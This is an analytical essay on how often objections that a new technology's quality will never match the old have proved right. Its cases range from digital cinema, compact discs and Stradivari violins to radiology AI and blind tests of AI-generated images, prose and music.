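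A sceptic who had rejected every one of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts would have been right slightly more often than they were. But about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. According to Albright, this is because the technologies behind computing had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Digital projection, digital sound, chess programs and machine translation all benefited from that trend, and their critics were doubting progress in the one field where most of the optimists' forecasts came true.

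#### Method and time horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine factors that might make forecasts more accurate. Only two made a significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical methods did better than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

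The research began as a project for the US Defense Department. In its largest version, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They had to leave out forecasts that were too vague to check, and many quality-gap objections would have been left out for the same reason.

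Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could happen in any year from 1997 to 2003. Of the technology forecasts, 37 per cent succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion only 16 per cent. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for exactly ten, so most of the loss of accuracy that Fye and colleagues found may happen within the first decade.

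The poor result for experts is weaker evidence against expert forecasting than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Some of that report's forecasts were also hard to interpret. For example, one predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat guessing, although she estimated that a random guess would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time, more often than the experts did. Her test showed only that the experts were not clearly worse than chance. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find the comparison with guessing convincing.

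Most of these studies scored predictions that something would happen, whereas a quality-gap objection predicts that something won't. A low success rate for the first kind of prediction is therefore weak evidence in the objectors' favour. If only 37 per cent of predicted technological events happened roughly on time, someone who predicted that each would miss its date would have been right 63 per cent of the time. But many objectors said "never", and some of the late events eventually happened, so a prediction of "never" would have been right less often.

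Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it is hard to learn much from any of this research. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Nobody knows how difficult their forecasts were either, which matters because a person can build an excellent record by predicting only what is obvious.

### Scoring the cases

For each of the nine main cases, the table shows whether the gap closed, what happened in the market, and roughly how long the gap took to close or has stayed open.

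| Newcomer and market | Gap | Newcomer's position | How the objectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital projection in cinemas | Temporary, closed within 12 years | Dominant | Wrong about both |
| Compact discs in recorded music | Temporary, closed within 25 years | Dominant | Wrong about both |
| Chess programs | Temporary, closed after 32 years | Dominant in analysis, marginal in human competition | Wrong about the gap, mostly silent about the market |
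| Machine translation of everyday text | Closed for some languages after about 65 years | Dominant by volume | Wrong about adoption, increasingly wrong about the gap |
| Hammond organ in American churches | Lasting, still open after 6 years, when the war came | Shared market | Right about the gap, half right about adoption |
| E-books in American consumer publishing | Temporary for the screen, lasting for other qualities | Shared market | Half right about adoption |
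| 3-D films in North America and Britain | Lasting so far, 73 years after the first boom | Marginal | Right about both so far |
| Films at 48 frames a second | Lasting so far, after 14 years | Marginal | Right about both so far |
| Plant-based meat in American shops | Lasting so far, after 10 years | Marginal | Right about both so far |

The gap closed or is closing in four cases, has lasted in four, and depends on the chosen quality in one. This even split comes from mixing well-known successes with well-known disappointments, so it doesn't show that objectors are right about half the time. People remember the first four cases because the experts lost a famous argument, and the last three are of interest because the newcomers disappointed their backers. Adding Go would lower the objectors' score, and adding another failed cinema format would raise it.

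The scores also depend on how one defines the market. The Hammond organ would score better if its row covered more than churches, as would 3-D films if their row covered more than two regions.

The cases can show which outcomes are possible. No newcomer in the table is dominant despite a lasting quality gap, but machine translation would have been classified that way in 2012. Bar-Hillel would then have been judged right about quality but wrong about adoption.

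To estimate a proper base rate, someone would need to collect objections without knowing whether they proved right. A researcher could go through twenty years of a trade paper such as The Diapason, record every claim that a new instrument lacked something the old one had, and only then look up what became of each new instrument. Most of them have probably been forgotten.

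## Why do some gaps close and others last?

About a third of the newcomers that started out worse in Sood and Tellis's study eventually overtook the incumbent. The explanations for these outcomes apply to different stages. Whether a gap closes probably depends most on whether engineers can measure the missing quality. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is more useful for explaining why people adopt a newcomer while it is still worse. Institutional rules and attachment to a product's origin help explain why people may not adopt it even after it has caught up.

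### Good enough before it is equal

Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the theory of disruptive innovation in the 1990s from the history of computer disk drives. As *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes it, established firms keep improving their products for their best customers until the products do more than many other customers need, which Christensen calls overshoot. A newcomer then offers a product that is worse by the usual measures but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. It appeals to the least demanding customers, or to people who had been buying nothing. Established firms see little profit in those customers and leave them to the newcomer, which improves its product until it suits mainstream customers too.

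Disk drives fitted this pattern well. Makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time, wanted storage capacity and saw no reason to give any up for a smaller drive. New firms therefore sold the 5.25-inch drive to makers of personal computers. In 1989 one of those firms, Seagate, bought the disk-drive business of Control Data, formerly the largest independent supplier of the bigger drives, according to the economist Joshua Gans in *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017).

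To see how the timing works, suppose the incumbent scores 100 on some measure of quality and improves by 10 per cent a year. The newcomer scores 25 and improves by 20 per cent a year. Most buyers need a score of 60.

| Year | Incumbent | Newcomer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 161 | 62 | 99 |
| 10 | 259 | 155 | 105 |
| 16 | 459 | 462 | −3 |

The newcomer becomes good enough during the fifth year, when the incumbent is still more than two and a half times as good. It catches up only after about 16 years, when 25 × 1.2ᵗ = 100 × 1.1ᵗ. The gap in points widens for the first eight years, so an expert who compared the products every year could correctly report that it was growing while customers were leaving.

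The example assumes that buyers' needs stay the same. If they rise by 10 per cent a year, the newcomer takes ten years to become good enough instead of five, and if they rise by 20 per cent, it never does. Overshoot is therefore the part of the theory that most needs checking.

### The test of 77 cases

For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked all 77 examples of disruption in Christensen's first two books on the subject. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case and did not mention disruption until the end of the interview. More than half of the experts were academics, according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). The others were writers of book-length histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries.

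| What the theory expects | Cases that fitted |
|---|---|
| Established firms were already improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) |
| Established firms floundered, meaning that they lost significant market share | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

Nine per cent is very low for cases that Christensen and a co-author had picked to illustrate the theory. King and Baatartogtokh also sided with the theory whenever experts on the same case disagreed. Most of the cases that didn't fit failed on overshoot, the theory's claim that existing products come to exceed what customers need. When King and Baatartogtokh asked a doctor whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive endoscopy arrived, the doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk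 of death?"

The journal then published several responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman). Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested the theory, that it has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The complaint about the number of experts is fair, since most cases must have rested on one person's opinion. But for the theory to fit a majority of the cases, the experts would have to be wrong about dozens of them, mostly in the same direction. Adding more elements would not help, because a case that fails one of four conditions also fails any longer list that includes that condition.

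The wording of the survey is a more serious problem. King and Baatartogtokh asked whether products had improved faster than "most customers" could absorb. In Christensen's theory, newcomers can start with only the least demanding customers, who already have more than they want, or with people who own nothing and want something cheap. Congregations that bought a Hammond organ instead of a harmonium were such customers, although pipe organs had not exceeded anyone's needs. Overshoot therefore probably occurs in more than 22 per cent of cases, at least at the bottom of the market.

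Christensen and his colleagues published forecasts for six industries in 2004, and by their account four came true. In a separate experiment, business students read disguised plans for ventures that Intel had launched and predicted which would survive. Their predictions improved after a short lesson in disruption theory. Christensen and his colleagues concede that the sample was small and that a venture's survival is a crude measure of disruption.

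Christensen's wrong predictions are at least as informative as his correct ones. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive companies were ignoring a new 1.8-inch drive, as others had ignored earlier small drives. Gary Marks, an executive at a drive manufacturer, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". But Marks was right, as the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives came to dominate and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch ones. Christensen also predicted that the iPhone would fail.

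Scholars still disagree about what the theory covers, and Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on it and proposed another definition. Most of the theory concerns why good managers lose, but a forecaster judging a quality-gap objection mainly needs to know whether a worse product can become good enough. Gans and two colleagues found evidence that it can in more than 50 years of data on speech-recognition companies. Software-only systems started with smaller vocabularies and more errors than systems built into special chips, but they were cheaper and more convenient, and the best of them improved. The study doesn't show how often newcomers that start with a worse product catch up.

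### Qualities that engineers can measure

When engineers can measure a gap, they can tell whether each change to a product narrows it. They can also divide up the work, compare rival designs and show managers that the spending is working. They can't do this with a complaint like "hollow, dry, and dead". The projectors' gaps in pixels and colour gradations were measurable, and they closed within a few years.

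Loudspeakers are a case where a matter of taste became measurable. Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio manufacturer Harman, had listeners rate loudspeakers in blind tests and compared the ratings with laboratory measurements. In an earlier experiment, Olive (2003) had found that the highest-rated loudspeakers had the flattest frequency response, meaning that they reproduced low, middle and high notes at the right relative strengths, and that they kept this balance for listeners sitting to one side. Engineers can therefore use a microphone for much of the work of building a loudspeaker that people will like.

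*Some New Evidence That Generation Y May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (Olive, 2010) reports the same pattern among 18 high-school students. Thirteen of them gave their highest average rating to the loudspeaker with the flattest response, which cost $500 a pair. The least accurate of the four cost $3,800. Harman makes the winning model, so it had an interest in the result, but the test was double-blind and the loudspeakers played at matched volume from the same position.

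The $3,800 loudspeaker also shows that a useful measurement does not guarantee a good product. Olive thought the maker of another loudspeaker had sacrificed its tonal balance to make it sound loudest in the shop. Firms improve what sells, which may not be what listeners prefer in a fair comparison.

Plant-based bacon is harder to explain this way. Its makers know from blind tests how far it trails real bacon, but they can't tell from the scores which ingredient to change, which makes the measurement less useful. Chess programs and language models partly avoided this problem because they could learn from millions of games or billions of words, even though nobody measured intuition or understanding. Food makers can't run tastings quickly enough to learn that way.

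### Can people's taste change instead?

A gap could also close without the new technology improving, if people came to like what it does. Psychologists have found that people often like things more after repeated exposure, up to a point. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), which looks for this effect in data on people listening to new songs, describes the usual pattern as an upside-down U, with interest rising over the first few hearings and then falling. If the same applied to sound quality, people who grew up with compressed music might prefer the way it sounds.

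Each year Jonathan Berger, a professor of music at Stanford University, played students orchestral music, jazz and rock in random order, some of it uncompressed and some compressed by various methods. He expected them to prefer the uncompressed versions. In an email quoted in Gizmodo's *iPods and Young People Have Utterly Destroyed Music*, he wrote that students instead preferred rock as an MP3 at 128 kilobits a second, a low-quality setting. Over six years their preference for MP3 grew, especially in music with cymbal crashes or loud brass. *Are iPods changing our perception of music?*, a report of a talk by Berger, says that students seemed to like the familiar "sizzle sounds" that MP3 adds.

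Many news organizations repeated the finding, but Berger did not publish the data. Olive emailed for details, got no answer, and tried to reproduce the test by guessing at the settings. In Olive's version, 18 high-school students, aged 15 to 18, compared short passages as 128-kilobit MP3s and at CD quality, without knowing which was which. They preferred the CD version in 145 of 216 trials, or 67 per cent. Only one student chose MP3 more often, in 7 of 12 trials, which could easily be chance.

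A larger test gave much the same result. *More Evidence that Kids (American and Japanese) Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (Olive, 2012) reports that 58 high-school and college students chose CD quality in 70 per cent of trials. If they chose the CD whenever they heard a difference and otherwise guessed, they heard the difference in about 40 per cent of trials. So it was audible but easy to miss, even in passages Olive had picked to reveal it, including applause.

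Olive's evidence is much stronger than Berger's because the numbers and methods are public. But the two don't quite contradict each other, because Berger described a trend over several years, while Olive tested students over a short period with different excerpts and equipment. Gizmodo's *Teens may not be as tin eared as we previously thought* also points out that Harman sells loudspeakers, which gives it a reason to hope that teenagers care about sound. Still, the teenagers of 2010 had grown up with MP3 players, so if familiarity had created a strong liking for sizzle, some of it should have shown up in Olive's results. Playing the same excerpts blind to a new group of students every year and publishing the scores would test the idea properly.

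Olive concluded that young people bought poor sound because it was cheap and portable. This explanation fits Christensen's account better than a change in taste would, since MP3s were good enough for listening on a bus.

People's tastes sometimes change to suit a new technology. Hammond organ players, for example, came to want the click that the company had tried to remove. But the decline of 3-D films after *Avatar* shows that such a change can't be counted on.

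### Stradivari and the new violins

The established product in violins is about three hundred years old. Many players believe that the instruments of Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", who worked in Cremona, Italy, have qualities that modern makers can't match. Claudia Fritz, an acoustics researcher in Paris, and Joseph Curtin, an American violin maker, led a series of blind tests of that belief.

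The first test took place in a hotel room during a 2010 violin competition in Indianapolis. According to The Strad, 21 violinists, most of them experienced professionals, tried three new violins, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The three old violins were worth roughly $10 million together, about a hundred times as much as the new ones. *Preferences among old and new violins*, by Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, reports that only 8 of the 21 players chose an old violin to take home. That is close enough to half that players may have had no general preference, but it is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for the old instruments. One participant, John Soloninka, said in National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012) that he had expected to tell them apart and could not.

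Critics complained about the hotel room. "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot," one distinguished violinist said, according to National Geographic. Fritz's team therefore invited ten leading soloists, seven of whom played old violins themselves, to try six old and six new instruments in a rehearsal room and then in a concert hall. *Ditch the Stradivarius?* (2017) reports that six soloists chose a new violin and four an old one when asked to pick a replacement for their own on a hypothetical tour. They guessed wrong about half the time when asked which violins were old.

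Another criticism was that listeners should be the judges. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), audiences near Paris and in New York heard new violins and Stradivaris played behind a screen. They found that the new violins projected better, with and without an orchestra, and generally preferred them. The Paris listeners also guessed whether each violin was old or new, and were right 122 times out of 273, or 44.7 per cent, according to Pacific Standard's *Debunking the Myth of the Miraculous Stradivarius*. Coin tosses would give a result at least that far from half about one time in twelve, so the listeners probably couldn't tell old from new.

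The test also contradicted a common explanation of why Stradivaris are special, that they sound quiet to the player but carry to the back of the hall. Bibliolore's *Roll over, Stradivari?* (2017) notes that violins that were quieter to the player tended to project less, and that the one that projected best was also the loudest to players.

These tests have limits. Curtin sells new violins, and another member of the team worked for a company that makes strings. The team could borrow only a few old instruments, and some Stradivaris are probably better than others. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* cites blind tests that favoured Stradivari, in which listeners could switch freely between recordings. It argues that people at a live test forget the first violin before they hear the second, and that the violins may not be equally loud. Stradivaris may therefore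 have a small advantage that shows up only in close comparisons. But a listener in a concert hall can't switch back and forth either, so the live tests are the better guide to what audiences notice.

Prices did not follow the results. A 1714 Stradivari sold for $15.3 million in 2022, and another from the same year sold for about $11.3 million in 2025. Buyers are paying for history, rarity, a famous maker and a possible investment as well as sound. Some players care about a violin's origin even when they have just chosen a new one. When the researchers asked one violinist to guess where the new violin he had picked was made, he answered, "I hope it's an [old] Italian."

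However, a preference for origin seems to protect a product's price better than its market share. Only about 500 of Stradivari's violins survive, so nearly all violinists play something else. The preference also helps only if buyers know the origin and can afford to pay more for it. Many people admired hand-drawn animation, but an expert told King and Baatartogtokh that computer animation replaced it because drawing by hand cost too much.

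### When the incumbent improves

A gap may also last because the incumbent gets better. A threatened industry has a strong reason to spend money on improvements it had put off, and it can borrow the newcomer's ideas. In the made-up example, suppose the incumbent starts improving at 20 per cent a year in year 5, the same rate as the newcomer. It then stays more than two and a half times as good for ever. That would not save its sales if most buyers still needed only a score of 60, which the newcomer has already passed.

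Medical imaging is the clearest case. In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt imaging that uses radiation, such as X-rays. King and Baatartogtokh report that better X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) instead pushed ultrasound into specialized uses such as prenatal care. The head of medical imaging at a large American hospital told them there was "no chance" of ultrasound taking over in the foreseeable future. This shows that an established technology can improve fast enough to stay ahead of a newcomer, but not that competition from the newcomer sped up the improvement, since doctors wanted better scans in any case. MRI is also a different technology from X-rays, so ultrasound lost partly to another newcomer.

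Manufacturers of wood products, by contrast, improved their materials too slowly to give builders what they wanted, and plastics replaced wood in many uses.

Much of the evidence that established firms survive a challenge is weak evidence that established technologies do. Gans describes how firms can beat a newcomer, buy it, or wait it out. Seagate fell behind when Conner Peripherals sold 3.5-inch drives, then bought Conner and became the largest seller of those drives. The older drive did not survive, so anyone who had objected that the smaller one would never be good enough would have been wrong.

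Typesetting went through several such changes. For decades printers cast type from hot metal on machines such as Mergenthaler's Linotype. A photographic process arrived in 1949, followed by cathode-ray tubes and then, in the mid-1970s, lasers. The new machines outperformed the old ones, yet Mergenthaler remained among the leaders for many years because it owned typefaces that newspapers and publishers needed. A customer who wanted Helvetica had to buy from Mergenthaler. Rivals' machines therefore lacked something important that better engineering could not supply, though a licence or a purchase could close that kind of gap in a day.

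### Institutions and the case of radiology

Even when a new technology is as good as the old one, someone with the authority to adopt it has to do so. Studios could make cinemas switch to digital projection by withdrawing film prints. In other fields, the rules or the people in charge hold the new technology back. King and Baatartogtokh point out that the American Bar Association limited how many hours of online courses an accredited law school could offer. The limit applied regardless of the quality of the courses.

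Clinical prediction is one of the longest-running cases in which a new method matched the old one but was not adopted. To predict whether a patient will relapse, a doctor or psychologist can rely on judgement or put the same facts into a statistical formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the available comparisons and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas and other fixed rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. The formulas' advantage held regardless of the clinicians' experience, and it was larger when the clinicians had information from an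 interview.

Clinicians nevertheless made little use of such formulas. One reason is probably that clinicians themselves decide whether to use a formula that would override their judgment. They also answer to patients and courts for their decisions, and having followed a formula may feel like a poor defence. In addition, many of the studies found the two methods about equally accurate, which gives a busy clinic little reason to change its routine.

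Radiology is a newer and much better-funded test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. This was the reverse of a quality-gap objection, because Hinton expected the technology to match radiologists and assumed that adoption would follow.

For breast screening, the forecast about quality has some strong support. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The software sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Digital Health, reported that the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per thousand women, against 5.0 in the other group, with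 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists and a similar rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers could have been harmless, so the rate of cancers that came to light between screenings also matters. In the follow-up results, published in The Lancet in 2026, that rate was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that screening with AI missed no more cancers than the usual method.

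The trial tested radiologists working with AI, since at least one radiologist still read every image. Its results show that hospitals could manage with far fewer readings, but not how well the software would have done alone.

Demand for radiologists has nevertheless grown. Mousa (2025) reports in Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The reasons are partly institutional. Some malpractice policies, for example, cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, so a hospital that let software work alone would carry the risk itself. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, taking about a third of radiologists' time in one study, and doctors tend to order more scans when reading them becomes faster and cheaper.

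## How have quality objections to generative AI fared?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures or sound on request. Its critics say it lacks understanding, intention or originality, which are about as hard to define as the life that Emerson Richards found lacking in the Hammond organ. But some have tied the complaint to something other people can check, such as a picture, a page of prose or a song.

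### Pictures that match the request

In June 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relation to one another. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such mistakes. A commenter named Vitor replied that drawing these scenes required "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as matching human intelligence in general.

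They bet $100 on it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available generator five requests, and it would draw ten pictures for each. One request was for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, for at least three requests, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

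| Date | Generator | Scenes drawn correctly | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's data-labelling firm |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the bet's official judge agreeing that he had won |

Vitor lost the bet, but later than the optimists had predicted. Alexander declared victory after three months, but Chen's staff disagreed. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90 per cent, but no model won that year.

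The bet was also easier to win than it sounds, because the generator got ten attempts at each scene. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would still win about three times in four. Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which is much better than the bet required.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The bet's five requests had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data. Marcus asked for an image of a stage that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite manage a scene with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key.

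Marcus was right that five familiar requests cannot establish a general ability. He also thinks the weakness is built into language models, so he expected such failures to remain easy to find until at least the end of 2027. That deadline is a year away, and generators have improved since his forecast. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car behind it. The astronaut has unexplained gripping toes, and the generator added an unrequested road sign.

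One striking picture is little evidence of how often a generator succeeds. "Easy to find" also can't be scored without a number, but Marcus nearly supplied one in 2025 when he found half a dozen failures in under an hour. Someone could repeat the test in December 2027 by giving him another hour and counting the failures he finds.

### Chiang's ten thousand choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most widely discussed case against AI-made fiction. He described art as the result of a great many choices. A writer makes roughly ten thousand of them in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other writers have made, which gives bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which gives derivative prose. Chiang thought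 neither could produce interesting art.

Chiang accepted that people could make art with such software. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL-E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang was willing to call someone who worked like that an artist. But he doubted that companies would build tools for people like Miller, because these companies are selling a lot of output for very little effort.

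Chiang also argued that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has none. His example was a television advertisement in which a father uses Google's chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. He conceded that the girl's own letter would probably have looked like countless others, but argued that it would have mattered because she meant it.

Some readers replied that people had once dismissed electric guitars and phone cameras too. That answers only part of Chiang's argument. He had discussed photography and thought it was different because photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices, and he did not expect people who type prompts to have that many. A stronger objection is that his arithmetic counts only the person's choices. The program also chooses words, and readers can judge whether those choices are dull.

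In Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell thought Chiang's main worries did not depend on what counts as art. Farrell was more concerned about variety. He cited research in which a model trained on the games of moderately skilled chess players beat those players because their mistakes cancelled out, much as they would in a majority vote. Farrell argued that while this improves chess play, culture needs some of the odd mistakes because a few of them lead to something new.

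### What readers preferred

In 2024 Porter and Machery found that ordinary readers could not tell AI-written poems from those of famous poets, and tended to rate the AI's higher. Few of those readers knew much about poetry, so the result is weak evidence of how experts would judge the poems.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both kinds of reader in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same assignments. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

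Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 28 writers were the expert readers, but they never judged their own work. The other 516 readers had been to college but had no special training. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for ordinary prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

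| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The experts' judgments of prompted AI support Chiang's charge of blandness, at least for the models of 2024, though the general readers never shared the complaint. The experts no longer found this weakness after a model was fine-tuned on one author, which shows that it was not inherent in the technology.

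The experiment compared AI imitations of those authors with human imitations, so it did not show that AI had matched the authors themselves. It also did not test Chiang's claim that imitation is derivative, because the assignment required everyone to imitate. The passages were short, and Chakrabarty and his colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time could not keep a plot and a theme coherent over thousands of words without human help.

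Cost may matter more to publishers than the scores do. Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating the text of a novel cost a median of $81, about 0.3 per cent of what the writers in the study would have charged for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book. But a publisher of cheap genre fiction might accept a lot of editing at that price, for the same reason that Harlequin tried machine translation in France.

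Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported a version of the experiment with 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI passage in 62 per cent after the AI was fine-tuned. The lay judges preferred the AI passages both before and after fine-tuning. The experts appear to be the same people as in the earlier experiment, so these results do not independently confirm it.

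The new part is a set of interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred passages written by a machine. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. They also tended to come to value writing less for its quality and more for the process and intention behind it. Chiang already held this view. It may be right, but it is no longer a claim about quality that a blind test could refute.

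### The case against AI prose

Critics who find AI writing poor still have decent evidence. Nearly all chatbot users prompt the model without fine-tuning it, and the experts rejected writing produced that way about three times in four. The experts also agreed reasonably well about the quality of those passages, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers scored only 0.08. So the experts were probably responding to something in the text, while the general readers' choices looked more like individual taste.

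Software could also detect the robotic voice. Pangram, a program that identifies AI-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and none of the human ones. The higher its score for AI authorship, the less the experts liked the passage. Clichés accounted for only about 16 per cent of that relationship, so most of what put the experts off was something else. Pangram flagged 3 per cent of the passages written by fine-tuned models.

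Farrell's worry about sameness has some support too, although a test with pairs of passages cannot address it, because a reader who sees one AI story at a time cannot tell that the next hundred have much the same plot. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites one study that found a lack of variety in AI-written plots and another in which AI stories favoured stability over change. Chakrabarty and his colleagues also cite earlier research in which writers who used AI produced less varied work as a group. A better test would give each reader twenty stories from one source and ask a week later how many they remember.

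All these results come from models that are about two years old, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do. The improvement from fine-tuning is a reason to expect a smaller gap. But a specialist's reaction to an AI-written mathematics paper in October 2026, described below, suggests that at least some newer AI writing is still very bad.

### Songs

In October 2025 the research firm Ipsos played three pieces of music to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that paid for the survey, announced that 97 per cent had failed. Deezer also licenses software that detects AI music, so it stood to gain from the result.

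The 97 per cent figure means less than it seems to, because listeners passed only if they were right about all three pieces, as O'Brien pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Someone who tossed a coin for each piece would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. The listeners did worse than that, which suggests that the music misled them. Two of the pieces were AI-made rock and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). When O'Brien played the same pieces to ten people, 43 per cent of their guesses were right. Several thought one AI song was so terrible that it had to be a trick, and guessed that it was real.

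Three pieces are too few to represent AI or human music. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a wider selection in *Echoes of Humanity*. They took songs that people had made with the AI service Suno and posted on Reddit, and paired them with songs that independent musicians had released before Suno existed. Listeners heard four pairs and said which song in each was AI-made. They could also answer "both", "neither" or "don't know", which all counted as wrong. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs.

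When listeners tried to pick the AI-generated song from a random pair, 53 per cent were right, which is not reliably better than guessing. When the two songs closely resembled each other, 66 per cent were right, and 75 per cent when the songs had lyrics. Similar songs were probably easier to judge because they draw attention to the voices, while a ballad and a metal song give a listener little to compare. Listeners who mentioned vocals or technical details did better than others, and so did those who had played an instrument for more than ten years.

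In 2025 there was still a small audible gap, similar to the difference between CD-quality and high-resolution sound. Few people would notice it unless they had something similar to compare. The songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and Suno had released a better model by the time the study came out, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*. The gap may well be smaller now.

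People listen to little AI-generated music, even though the gap in quality between it and human-made music is small. The table gives Deezer's figures, and those for 2026 come from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made tracks uploaded each day | over 50,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all uploads | 34% | over 50% on peak days |
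| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Fraudulent share of those streams | up to 70% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

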